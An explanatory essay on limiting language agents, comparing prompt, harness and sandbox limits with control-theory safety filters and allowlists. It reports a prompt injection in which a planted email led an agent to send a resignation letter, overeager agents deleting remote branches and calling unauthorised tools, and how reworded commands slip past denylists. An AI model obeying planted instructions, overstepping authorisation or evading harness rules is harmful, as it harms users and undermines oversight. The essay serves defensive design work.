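# Can safe operating limits for open-ended AI agents be written in advance?

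## Language agents and the limits placed on them

A language agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and reading the results. A language model on its own only produces text, so engineers add software that turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, calling a software tool or sending an email. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are agents that write and repair software, often on the developer's own computer. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode that clicks and types on web pages for its user.

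Agents can do damage when they act, so the people who build and use them try to set limits in advance. A written limit is an explicit statement, made before the agent runs, of what it may do or reach, such as "Change nothing outside this folder" or a list of websites the agent may contact. Control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft and robots, have an older and stricter practice. They define a safe set, which contains the states the machine may occupy, and prove that the machine never leaves it. Whether written limits can give users of language agents similar assurance depends first on how those agents work.

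### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the cycle on which Codex runs, and other agents follow much the same one. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a text prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

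Anthropic's developer documentation includes an example of a short run. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file and the tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves properly. The model first replies with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns output showing three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file, and the harness supplies both. Next, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests, which now pass. Its fourth reply is a sentence telling the user that the bug is gone, and the loop ends.

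In this run, the model only emits requests, and the harness either acts on them or does not. The model never touches a file itself. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents that work with shared data, uses the term "execution boundary" for the line between what a model decides and what then happens, and argues that enforcement is possible only there.

A refusal at that boundary does not normally end the run. The harness returns a rejection message in place of the result, and the model, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. The prompt grows with every step, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When space runs short, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may omit specific early instructions. If a user typed "leave the database alone" in the first message, those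 words may be gone two hundred tool calls later. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request.

### What makes an agent open-ended

Not every program that uses a language model is an agent in this sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the sequence of steps in code, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. It recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or set the path in advance. The test-fixing task is a small example. The user states a goal in ordinary language and names no commands, and each request depends on the result of the previous one. If the tests had failed because a software package was missing, the same instruction would have led to quite different commands.

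Coding agents usually have a command shell, the text interface through which a person can start any program on a computer. The shell tool definition that Bolin reproduces requires only a command, which can be anything, and has optional fields for a folder to run it in and a time limit. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A single tool can therefore let an agent do nearly everything the user's account can, so the number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

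Ordinary software, such as an Android app, has a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an analyst can compare the list with the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has no developer-written program for the task and no fixed code to analyse, because it in effect makes up a new program for each request. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and discuss faults in it. The tightest policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written this policy before the user typed the request, and it becomes too permissive if the user next asks only for a summary of the issue.

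### Where a limit can sit

A limit on an agent can sit in the instructions, in the harness, or in the operating system or network underneath.

A limit in the instructions is text in the prompt. It takes almost no effort to write and can express anything language can, including "do nothing that would embarrass the customer", which no programmer knows how to turn into code. But no step in the agent's loop checks it. *ContextCov* (2026), which proposes a way to turn instruction files into automatic checks, describes the files as passive text that agents can violate when the surrounding material conflicts with it or a long prompt dilutes it. Developers still rely on such text. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how agentic systems constrain their calls to language models, found that 67% of the constraints belonging to the prompt stage were requests that the program never verified.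 Some of those would be hard to verify mechanically, but 268 of the constraints that appeared only in a prompt, across 27 systems, concerned things ordinary code can always check, such as the length of a list.

Training a model to behave well has the same weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that varies with the input and the context. Anthropic argues similarly in *How we contain Claude across products* that prompts, training and automatic classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, not what it is able to do. It reported there in May 2026 that single attempts to hijack its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to each failure, the success rate was around 5 to 6%. The 0.1% figure is excellent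 for most purposes, but it is not an upper limit on how often a persistent attacker can succeed.

A limit in the harness works differently, because the harness executes the tool calls. In Claude Code, a user can write rules that allow an action, forbid it, or make the harness stop and ask. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces these rules. Instructions influence what the model attempts, but not what the harness allows. A rule that forbids an entire tool also hides that tool from the model.

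*Subjects, Not Authors* cites an experiment on software that filters which tools an agent is offered. When the only restriction was a prompt instruction to avoid certain tools, agents called unauthorised tools at rates of 48.5 to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered the rates to between 4.0 and 37.0%. When the software filtered the tools, the rate was 0%, because agents were never offered the unauthorised ones. This result does not show what agents did with the tools they were allowed to use.

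The harness also inspects only the tool call, which can be a poor description of what will happen. A rule about shell commands compares the command's text with a pattern, but a command written differently may start the same program, so Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, similarly state that these rules govern tool calls and not the processes those calls start. The problem is worse for browser agents, whose tool calls may be clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write a policy at that level, where a click that posts a comment looks like any other click.

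Even a simple numerical limit needs some care. Claude Code lets a developer cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have stopped the run on auth.ts before the edit. A developer can also cap spending, but the harness can't count the cost of a reply until the reply arrives. Anthropic notes that spending can therefore exceed the cap by the cost of one reply, plus whatever any subagents spend before they stop.

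The operating system or network can enforce limits on running programs, usually through a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts what a program can read, change or contact. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, these restrictions in Claude Code cover every shell command and every process a command starts, and they hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that, by default, Codex on a user's machine has no network access and can write only in the current workspace. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before it acts.

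Codex's sandbox limit is both described in the prompt and enforced by the operating system. Bolin explains that the description, which the harness adds, tells the model which folders it can write to and when to ask for permission. Without this description, the model would presumably waste effort on forbidden commands, but the operating system would still block them. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

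The harness and the operating system bind the agent whatever the model decides, each over the part of the action it can detect, while instructions and training do not bind it at all. Binding limits are useful in practice because nobody has to foresee why the agent might misbehave. Anthropic observes that if credentials never enter a sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

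### Prompt injection and overeager action

Two kinds of misbehaviour recur in the literature on these limits, and they have opposite origins.

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to divert it from the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports a case from the company's own tests. An automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user then asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the resignation. OpenAI trained a newer version of the agent against the kinds of attack its automated attacker had found, but it expects that prompt injection, like fraud against people, will probably never be fully solved.

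A useful agent has to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent that is summarising a GitLab issue, finds that the issue depends on another one, and sensibly summarises both. This differs from a prompt injection in who wrote the text that changed the task and how much the task changed, but present agents have little reliable information about where an instruction came from.

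An overeager action is one meant to help with the task but beyond what the user authorised. It can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

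Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often coding agents overstep on harmless tasks and tested whether instructed limits prevent it. They prepared two versions of each scenario, identical except that one stated what the agent was authorised to touch. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios with the statement and 17.1% without it. Judging by the reported significance level, the difference rests on about a dozen of roughly seventy scenarios, so the effect is clear but its exact size is uncertain. Removing the statement also raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every underlying model the researchers could compare.

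The researchers conclude that the agent was matching its behaviour to the declaration rather than working out the boundary from the task. That seems right, but the result also supports giving explicit instructions. In this test, Claude Code kept to the limits the user spelled out and overreached where none had been written.

Product design also affects how often agents overstep. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, says the benchmark has 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs, and reports that products which let the agent continue by default overstepped substantially more often than one that stops to ask. A later benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. It includes only scenarios that passed checks for their power to discriminate between good and bad behaviour, so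 developers should not expect the same rate in everyday work.

### The question

*Mozi* (2026), which describes a system of agents for drug discovery, states the aim of written limits in terms familiar from control engineering. Let $A$ be all the actions open to an agent, and let $A_{\text{valid}}$ be the actions in $A$ that satisfy a set of hard constraints. The agent's policy, the rule that chooses its next action based on its present situation, should select only from $A_{\text{valid}}$, whereas standard agents can select any action in $A$.

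If software can test the constraints, a harness that refuses every other action can fairly easily guarantee that each action it executes lies in $A_{\text{valid}}$. This guarantee is weaker than the one a safe set gives a controller, because a safe set consists of acceptable conditions of the machine and its surroundings, and the engineer's proof covers everything that happens from then on. A delete command that satisfies every constraint may be harmless on one branch and ruinous on another, depending on the state of the project and on what the user wanted, which the user has usually expressed only in part. Whoever writes the limits also cannot assume that an agent will keep to familiar routes. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also more likely to reach a goal by a route that no one foresaw, and so that no written restriction covers.

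For written limits to do for a language agent what a safe set does for a controller, someone would have to describe, before the run, a region wide enough for the agent to do its work and narrow enough that nothing inside it leads to serious harm. Some mechanism would also have to keep the agent inside that region. Engineers have such mechanisms and can name most of their gaps, but it is much less clear that anyone can write the description.

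## What control theory means by a safe region

Control engineers have worked out in detail what a description of a safe region must contain. The simple example of a car driving towards a wall shows how their method works and why the most obvious description of safety fails.

### State, input and dynamics

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, defines the state $x$ of a system as a collection of variables that is enough to predict how the system will behave. For a car on a straight road with a wall at the end, its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$ towards the wall are enough.

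The input, $u$, is what the controller sets at each moment. Here it is the car's acceleration, which is negative when the driver brakes. Suppose the car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and speed up at up to 3 m/s², so $u$ lies between −5 and 3.

The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. Engineers usually write them as

$$x' = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $x'$ is the rate of change of the state. The term $f(x)$ describes what the system does when the input is zero, and $g(x)$ describes how the input pushes on each variable. For the car, $d' = -v$ and $v' = u$. The gap to the wall closes at whatever speed the car has, and the pedals act only on the speed. The driver has no direct control over the distance, which is the source of all the trouble in this example.

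The engineer also has to say what counts as harm. Hsu and colleagues use the term "failure set" for the states the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states with $d < 0$, in which it has gone into the wall.

### Why "no collision yet" is not enough

Some of the other states are also unsafe, so requiring $d$ to be at least 0 is not enough to prevent a crash. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs $v^2/(2 \cdot 5)$ metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. If the car is 30 m from the wall at that speed, it satisfies the rule with 30 m to spare. But even with the brakes fully on from that moment, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

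An action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a state from which nobody can prevent a later failure. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) call this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control in *Human-AI Safety*. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

A set of states that are not yet bad is safe only if it is also forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside the set stays inside it. Whether the system stays inside depends on its controller, so engineers call a set control invariant if some controller could keep the system in it. Hsu and colleagues define a safe set as a control invariant set that contains no failure states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a standard introduction, uses the term "allowable set" for the larger region of states that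 merely break no rule.

To turn the allowable set into a safe one in the car's case, the engineer subtracts the stopping distance:

$$h(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 5}, \qquad S = \{(d, v) : h(d, v) \ge 0\}.$$

The function $h$ gives the number of metres that would be left between the car and the wall after an emergency stop. (The formula is for a car moving towards the wall; if the car is standing still or backing away, $h$ is $d$.) For the doomed car, $h$ is 30 − 40 = −10, so the new rule excludes it. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use the same function, with a general braking limit in place of 5, to show why a rule about position alone fails.

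A theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s gives a test for invariance. If a smooth function $h$ defines the set, and its slope does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any point of the boundary. The rule $d \ge 0$ fails the test. Its boundary is the wall itself, and a car that arrives there with any speed has $d' = -v$, which is negative whatever the driver does with the pedals. For the corrected function, a little calculus gives

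$$h' = -v - \frac{v}{5}u,$$

which is exactly zero when $u = -5$. A car on the boundary of $S$ can therefore stay on it by braking fully, and it comes to rest just as it touches the wall.

The corrected set is smaller than the first, and engineers worry about how much smaller it has to be. Hsu and colleagues note that finding some safe set is usually easy. A robot that never moves will never collide with anything in a static environment, but it may be of little use to customers. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that couldn't find a safe gap when merging onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The largest safe set, or one close to it, is more useful but much harder to find.

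### The barrier condition

Nagumo's test applies only at the boundary, so it is little help to a controller deciding what to do 100 m from the wall. One early remedy was to require that $h$ not decrease anywhere, which is safe but far too strict. For the car, $h' \ge 0$ means $u \le -5$ whenever it is moving, so the driver would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall.

The modern definition lets $h$ fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In the version that Ames and colleagues give, $h$ is a control barrier function if there is a suitable function $\alpha$ such that, at every state under consideration,

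$$\sup_{u \in U} \Big[ \nabla h(x) \cdot \big( f(x) + g(x)u \big) \Big] \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The expression in square brackets is the rate at which $h$ changes if the controller applies the input $u$. It combines the gradient $\nabla h$, which gives the sensitivity of $h$ to each state variable, with the rate at which those variables are changing. $U$ is the set of inputs the machine can produce, and "sup" means the highest rate over that set, so the condition requires only that some available input keep $h$ from falling too fast. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero at zero and sets the fastest permitted fall in $h$.

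Engineers often choose $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, a margin of 40 m may shrink by up to 20 metres per second, but a margin of 2 m by only 1 metre per second. If a controller respects this limit throughout, then

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\, e^{-\gamma t},$$

and a margin that starts out positive never reaches zero. A car that begins with 40 m to spare still has at least 14.7 m after two seconds.

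The constant also determines when the controller has to react. A small $\gamma$ forces the car to brake early and gently, while a large one lets it brake late. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the corresponding constant in a discrete-time version to adjust between these two behaviors.

Ames and colleagues state that a controller keeps the set forward invariant if it satisfies the condition at every state and its output varies smoothly enough with the state. They also state that if some controller can keep the system inside a closed, bounded set with a well-behaved boundary, then $h$ satisfies the condition within that set for some $\alpha$. In that sense, the condition is no stricter than it needs to be.

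They also point out that a controller satisfying the condition brings the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside the set. Outside the set, $h$ is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the condition requires $h$ to rise. This works only where the machine has an input strong enough to make $h$ rise, and the doomed car has no such input.

### Safety filters

A safety filter is a piece of software that sits between a controller and the machine and changes the controller's commands when they would be unsafe. It takes the proposed input, $u_{\text{des}}$, and applies the nearest input that meets the barrier condition:

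$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \| u - u_{\text{des}} \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big( f(x) + g(x)u \big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

If the proposed input already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Because the input enters the condition only through the term $g(x)u$, finding the nearest safe input is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step.

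For a car moving towards the wall, the condition rearranges to

$$u \le -5 + \frac{5\gamma h}{v}.$$

The filter outputs the driver's request or this ceiling, whichever is lower. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) derives the same rule for an object approaching a wall, but with the axis reversed, so its filter takes the larger of the two inputs.

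Suppose that the car is travelling at 20 m/s, that $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second, and that the driver asks to speed up at 2 m/s²:

| Distance to wall | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration permitted | What the filter applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² | +2 m/s², as requested |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 30 m | −10 m | −6.25 m/s² | Nothing the brakes can deliver is enough |

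At 100 m the driver does not notice the filter. At 60 m the filter turns a request to accelerate into moderate braking, but it would not have changed the driver's input if the driver had already been braking at 4 m/s². In the last row the problem has no solution because the car is outside the safe set. A car that started inside the set with the filter running would never leave it.

The guarantee does not depend on who or what proposes the input. Hsu and colleagues prove that a system starting in a state the filter's check accepts will avoid the failure set under every possible task controller, including one that tries to crash. Engineers can therefore design the filter without knowing the task, and the task controller without considering safety. *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) names human operators and machine-learned controllers as two cases where this is valuable,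 since neither comes with a proof of good behaviour, and language models lack one too.

There is good evidence that the approach works on real machines. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet in fourteen scenarios over five flights. As far as they know, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The limits covered g-forces, minimum and maximum altitude, the boundary of the permitted airspace, and combinations of these. All the limits held, including in scenarios where the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

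Their filter differs slightly from the one above. It blends the pilot's command with a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The blend depends on a weight between 0, where the pilot has full control, and 1, where the backup manoeuvre replaces the pilot's command. The weight rises only as the aircraft nears a limit. Five flights are a small sample. Every limit concerned a physical quantity that an aircraft can measure, so the test shows what the method can do when its assumptions are close to true.

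### The five premises

A safety guarantee specifies the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular kind of failure. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain. For a self-driving car, they might be certain roads, in daylight, in dry weather. Hsu and colleagues say the common objection that this kind of work promises absolute safety, and so sets an impossible standard, is a misunderstanding.

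Underneath the conditions for any particular machine lie five general premises, and it is far from obvious that a language agent satisfies them.

1. The designer knows the relevant state variables. If the engineer leaves speed out of the car's state, no rule about distance can repair the omission. A rule that keeps the car at least 100 m away looks generous, but any car going faster than about 32 m/s needs more than that to stop. Yu, in *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about robot arms: including velocity lets the designer judge the arm by where it is heading as well as by its present posture. Speed is an easy variable to remember. Tyre wear and ice are easier to forget, and the mathematics gives no warning when one is missing.

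2. Harm is a function of those variables. The failure set is a region of the state space, so somebody has to be able to look at the numbers in a state and tell whether it is a failure. A collision is simply $d < 0$. Other harms resist this treatment. Bajcsy and Fisac, who propose extending safety filters to chatbots, imagine a child who asks one for help preparing food. If the chatbot just says to take a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. They list this among the safety constraints that are hard to specify exhaustively by hand.

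3. The designer knows the dynamics within bounds. Suppose rain cuts the car's maximum braking from 5 to 4 m/s², and the filter still assumes 5. From 20 m/s the car now needs 50 m to stop. At 45 m the filter computes a margin of +5 m, although the car will hit the wall at about 6 m/s even if it brakes fully at once. The engineer does not need the exact figure to prevent this, only a reliable worst case. If braking never falls below 4 m/s², the function $d - v^2/(2 \cdot 4)$ restores the guarantee, at the price of keeping the car 10 m further back at that speed.

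4. The controller can measure the state. The car's filter needs $d$ and $v$ at every moment, and sensors have errors. Here too a bound is enough. If the distance reading may be wrong by 2 m and the speed reading by 0.5 m/s, then a car that reads 20 m/s has to keep a measured distance of about 44 m instead of 40.

5. A safe action always exists. Within $S$, the car can always fall back on full braking. Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter relies on some fallback of this kind. The filter may never use it, but it blocks any action that would take the option away. If there is no fallback, the filter can detect danger and do nothing about it. The system must also start inside the safe set, since the filter can't undo a bad beginning.

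Much technical work addresses the third and fourth premises, because engineers know that their models and sensors are imperfect. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) constructs versions of the barrier condition that tolerate disturbances and errors in the estimated state, each up to a stated size. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a relaxed version of the original set remains invariant despite disturbances. A robot whose sensors cannot see everything can treat unseen space as occupied. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot avoids collisions in an unmapped but static environment if it starts at rest in space it knows to be free and its filter rejects every action after which it could no longer stop within such space.

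All of these results use a bound in place of exact knowledge, so they depend on the bound being right. Moon and colleagues list events that can violate it, such as another car cutting in too close, a component failing, or a nail piercing a battery cell and starting a fire. They design a controller around two nested sets, so that if something pushes the system out of the inner set, the outer, failsafe set is still forward invariant. Their inspiration was the airliner that lost its engines over New York in 2009. Its pilot could no longer hold a safe altitude but could still land on the Hudson River.

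An engineer who can't justify any worst-case assumption may instead require that the system avoid failure with a probability of, say, 99.9%. Hsu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car. The most dangerous events on the road tend to be rare, so they may barely affect the estimated probability. The guarantee also permits some failures even if every assumption is true.

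The fifth premise can fail even when each limit is sensible on its own. In the car example, a lorry following 5 m behind might make full braking as dangerous as hitting the wall. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the filter's optimisation problem may have no solution when safety constraints conflict with the limits of the motors or brakes. For systems with linear dynamics and linear safety limits, they derive checks that the designer can use to determine in advance where a solution exists.

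### Finding the function

The car example is misleadingly simple because its barrier function is a line of school physics. For most machines, nobody can simply write one down. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe constructing control invariant sets as perhaps the most fundamental challenge in the field. Chen and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult". They add that users of barrier functions sometimes overlook this step because the filter is so easy to run once a function is available.

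Formulas for the safe region exist for some simple systems. *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) extends the idea of a stopping distance to systems whose input affects position through a longer chain of rates of change than a brake does.

An exact method for general systems computes the largest safe set by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. In practice, it covers the state space with a grid and works backwards from failure, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car, which has two variables, needs 10,000 points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables, and Hsu and colleagues put it at six. A robot arm with six joints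 has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

Engineers often simplify the problem. Some assume that the motors and brakes have unlimited strength. Others assume that the controller sets velocity directly, which amounts to the same thing, because an instant change of speed would take infinite force. Under such an assumption, an engineer might tell the car to keep at least two seconds' travel from the wall. At 20 m/s this gives 40 m, exactly the stopping distance, but at 30 m/s it gives 60 m, and the car needs 90 m to stop. According to Chen and colleagues, these simplifications may work at low speeds, but safety then depends on how the parameters are tuned, and good test results don't guarantee safety in untested cases.

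Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate safe sets for complicated machines. Hsu and colleagues find these networks useful in practice, but warn that a filter that uses one to classify states as safe has no guarantee unless something else verifies its decisions.

The other common complaint is about modelling. Singletary's thesis reports that barrier functions are used less in the real world than the theory's popularity would suggest, because they require a very accurate model of the system and can be difficult to formulate properly. Garg and colleagues list finding a valid function first among the major challenges, followed by limits on the inputs and uncertainty about the model.

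Commercial software now automates much of the routine work. MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions*, part of the documentation for the engineering package Simulink, describes ready-made components that solve the optimisation problem at each step. The engineer still has to supply the dynamics and the function $h$. MathWorks also warns that the filter alters the original controller's commands, so the combined system may no longer meet the original design goals and the engineer has to check it again.

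The most practical way around this difficulty is to use a backup manoeuvre. The engineer first chooses a small set of states that are obviously safe, such as all those in which the car is standing still in front of the wall, and a manoeuvre that leads there, such as full braking. Any other state counts as safe if the manoeuvre, started from that state, would reach the small set without breaking a limit on the way. Software can check this while the machine is running by simulating the manoeuvre a few seconds ahead, so nobody needs a formula for the whole safe set. Chen and colleagues show that this procedure gives exactly the stopping-distance rule for the car, and that with a good manoeuvre the resulting set is close to the largest possible one in many practical problems. The F-16 filter uses this approach. Before it could run, its designers had to supply a model of the aircraft's dynamics,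 a function that encoded the limits, and a manoeuvre that reliably returned the aircraft to normal flight.

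## Allowlists: rules about individual actions

The designers of the F-16 filter had a model of how the aircraft would respond to each command. Nobody has a comparable model of a software project, with its files, servers and colleagues, so people who deploy language agents mostly write rules about actions instead of states. The harness receives every action as a tool call before it runs and can easily check the call against a list.

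### Refusing by default

An allowlist is a list of permitted actions or destinations. The harness refuses everything else or sends it to someone for approval. A denylist is a list of forbidden actions or destinations, and the harness permits everything else. The choice between them matters when nobody can list all the possible actions, because otherwise either list could express the same rule. For example, an agent with a command shell can start any program on the computer. If the user installs a new program after the list is written, a denylist lets the agent run it, whereas with an allowlist the harness would refuse it or send it for approval.

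The classic argument for allowlists comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which advised designers to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". They called this principle fail-safe defaults and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. In a large system, they argued, designers will give some objects too little thought, so it is safer if nobody can reach those objects until someone grants access. They also argued that mistakes are easier to notice in a list of permissions. A missing permission makes the system refuse a legitimate request, and people soon find out, whereas a missing exclusion makes it grant a request it should have refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

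Denylists for agents often have this problem. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 denylists from public projects and found that 69.0 to 98.6% did not fully block the operations they were meant to block. They also found that repairing them would require adding 217 commands on average.

When an action is not on the allowlist, agent products usually ask the user about it instead of refusing it. Claude Code has a stricter mode, which Anthropic recommends for unattended runs, in which the harness denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user. In ordinary use, the protection depends on how carefully the user reviews each prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts probably concern routine commands, but it also takes the high rate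 as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

### How a rule matches a command

OpenAI (2026) has published two of the rules it uses internally for Codex. One permits `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which show proposed code changes on GitHub. The other permits `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which report on programs running under Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers. All five commands only display information. An engineer looking for a fault may need them many times a day, and the rules let Codex run them without asking.

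OpenAI's *Rules*, a page of developer documentation, explains how Codex matches commands to rules. Codex splits the command into words and compares them with the rule's pattern one by one from the left. The pattern `gh pr view` matches `gh pr view 7888`, even with further options at the end. It doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`, although the command displays the same thing. Each rule's decision is allow, prompt or forbid, and when several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. When the agent joins several simple commands in one line, Codex checks each separately, so approving one doesn't approve the others. If the line uses shell features that make splitting unreliable, Codex compares the whole line with the rules as a single command.

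Most errors in this kind of matching are the kind Saltzer and Schroeder preferred. If a harmless command doesn't match the pattern, the user has to answer one extra question. But when a rule that forbids something uses the same literal comparison, it fails to block a harmful command that is worded differently.

Anthropic has also built a list into Claude Code. In auto mode, where a reviewer model handles most approvals instead of the user, Anthropic exempts a fixed set of tools that cannot modify state, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code. Claude Code also recognises a set of read-only shell commands, including `ls`, which lists a folder's contents, and `grep`, which searches text. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a similar setting, where the agent runs only known-safe read operations on its own and needs approval for commands that can change state.

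It is hard to tell which commands only read data. The program `find` searches for files but can also delete them. `ps` lists running programs, but one of its options also prints their environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. Changing to another folder and running the version-control program git are each harmless alone, but when git runs in the new folder, it may start programs that the folder's contents specify. Anthropic lists these among the cases where Claude Code, in manual mode, asks for permission first. It also asks when it cannot parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. Each exception is sensible, and their number suggests that even a modest allowlist requires a lot of knowledge about individual programs.

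A rule may also leave the most important part of an action unrestricted. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes finer checks on tool calls, gives the example of a send_money tool that takes a recipient and an amount. If the allowlist names only the tool, the agent can pay anyone. An entry therefore permits a set of actions, one for each combination of inputs it allows, and whoever writes the entry has to find all of them acceptable.

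### The condition for preserving a safe set

Control theory supplies an exact test for such a list. Let $S$ be a safe set and $A$ the set of all actions the allowlist permits, with their arguments filled in. Let $T(x, a)$ be the state that results when the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$. The allowlist preserves $S$ if

$$T(x, a) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } a \in A.$$

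If this holds and the agent starts in $S$, it is still in $S$ after its first action, therefore also after its second, and so on for a run of any length. The set is forward invariant whichever allowed actions the agent takes. If the condition fails for one pair, an agent that reaches that state and takes that action leaves the safe set, and the list does not prevent it. The condition also assumes that only the agent changes the state. On a shared project other people change it too, so a complete condition would also have to cover anything they might do between the agent's actions.

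The phrase "for every $x$" makes this far more demanding than the test that a safety filter applies. The filter in the car example checks each command against the current distance and speed, so it can permit acceleration far from the wall and insist on full braking close to it. An allowlist stays the same everywhere. The largest one that preserves $S$ contains only the actions that are safe in all of its states:

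$$A_{\max} = \bigcap_{x \in S} \{\, a : T(x, a) \in S \,\}.$$

For the car, $S$ includes states on the boundary, where only full braking is safe, so the list would have one entry. In general, an action can be on the list only if it is safe in every state in $S$. This is a problem for an open-ended agent, which people value because it can work in many different situations.

### Reading, formatting and pushing

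Nobody can write out $S$ for a real software project, but a rough version is enough to test the condition on ordinary actions. Suppose a project is in a safe state when its owners can recover all their work, no secret has reached anyone who should not have it, and the code that other people depend on still works.

Reading a file does not change it, so reading cannot destroy work or break code, but it can expose a secret. If the file contains a password, the password enters the agent's prompt, and the model can use it in any later tool call. On Windows, just looking up a file on another computer can send the user's credentials to that computer, and Anthropic has Claude Code ask before such reads in most modes. In auto mode, Claude Code also asks the first time the agent's file tools reach outside the project's folders. Reading therefore meets the condition only where there are no secrets to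 read, or where something other than the allowlist keeps secrets out of reach.

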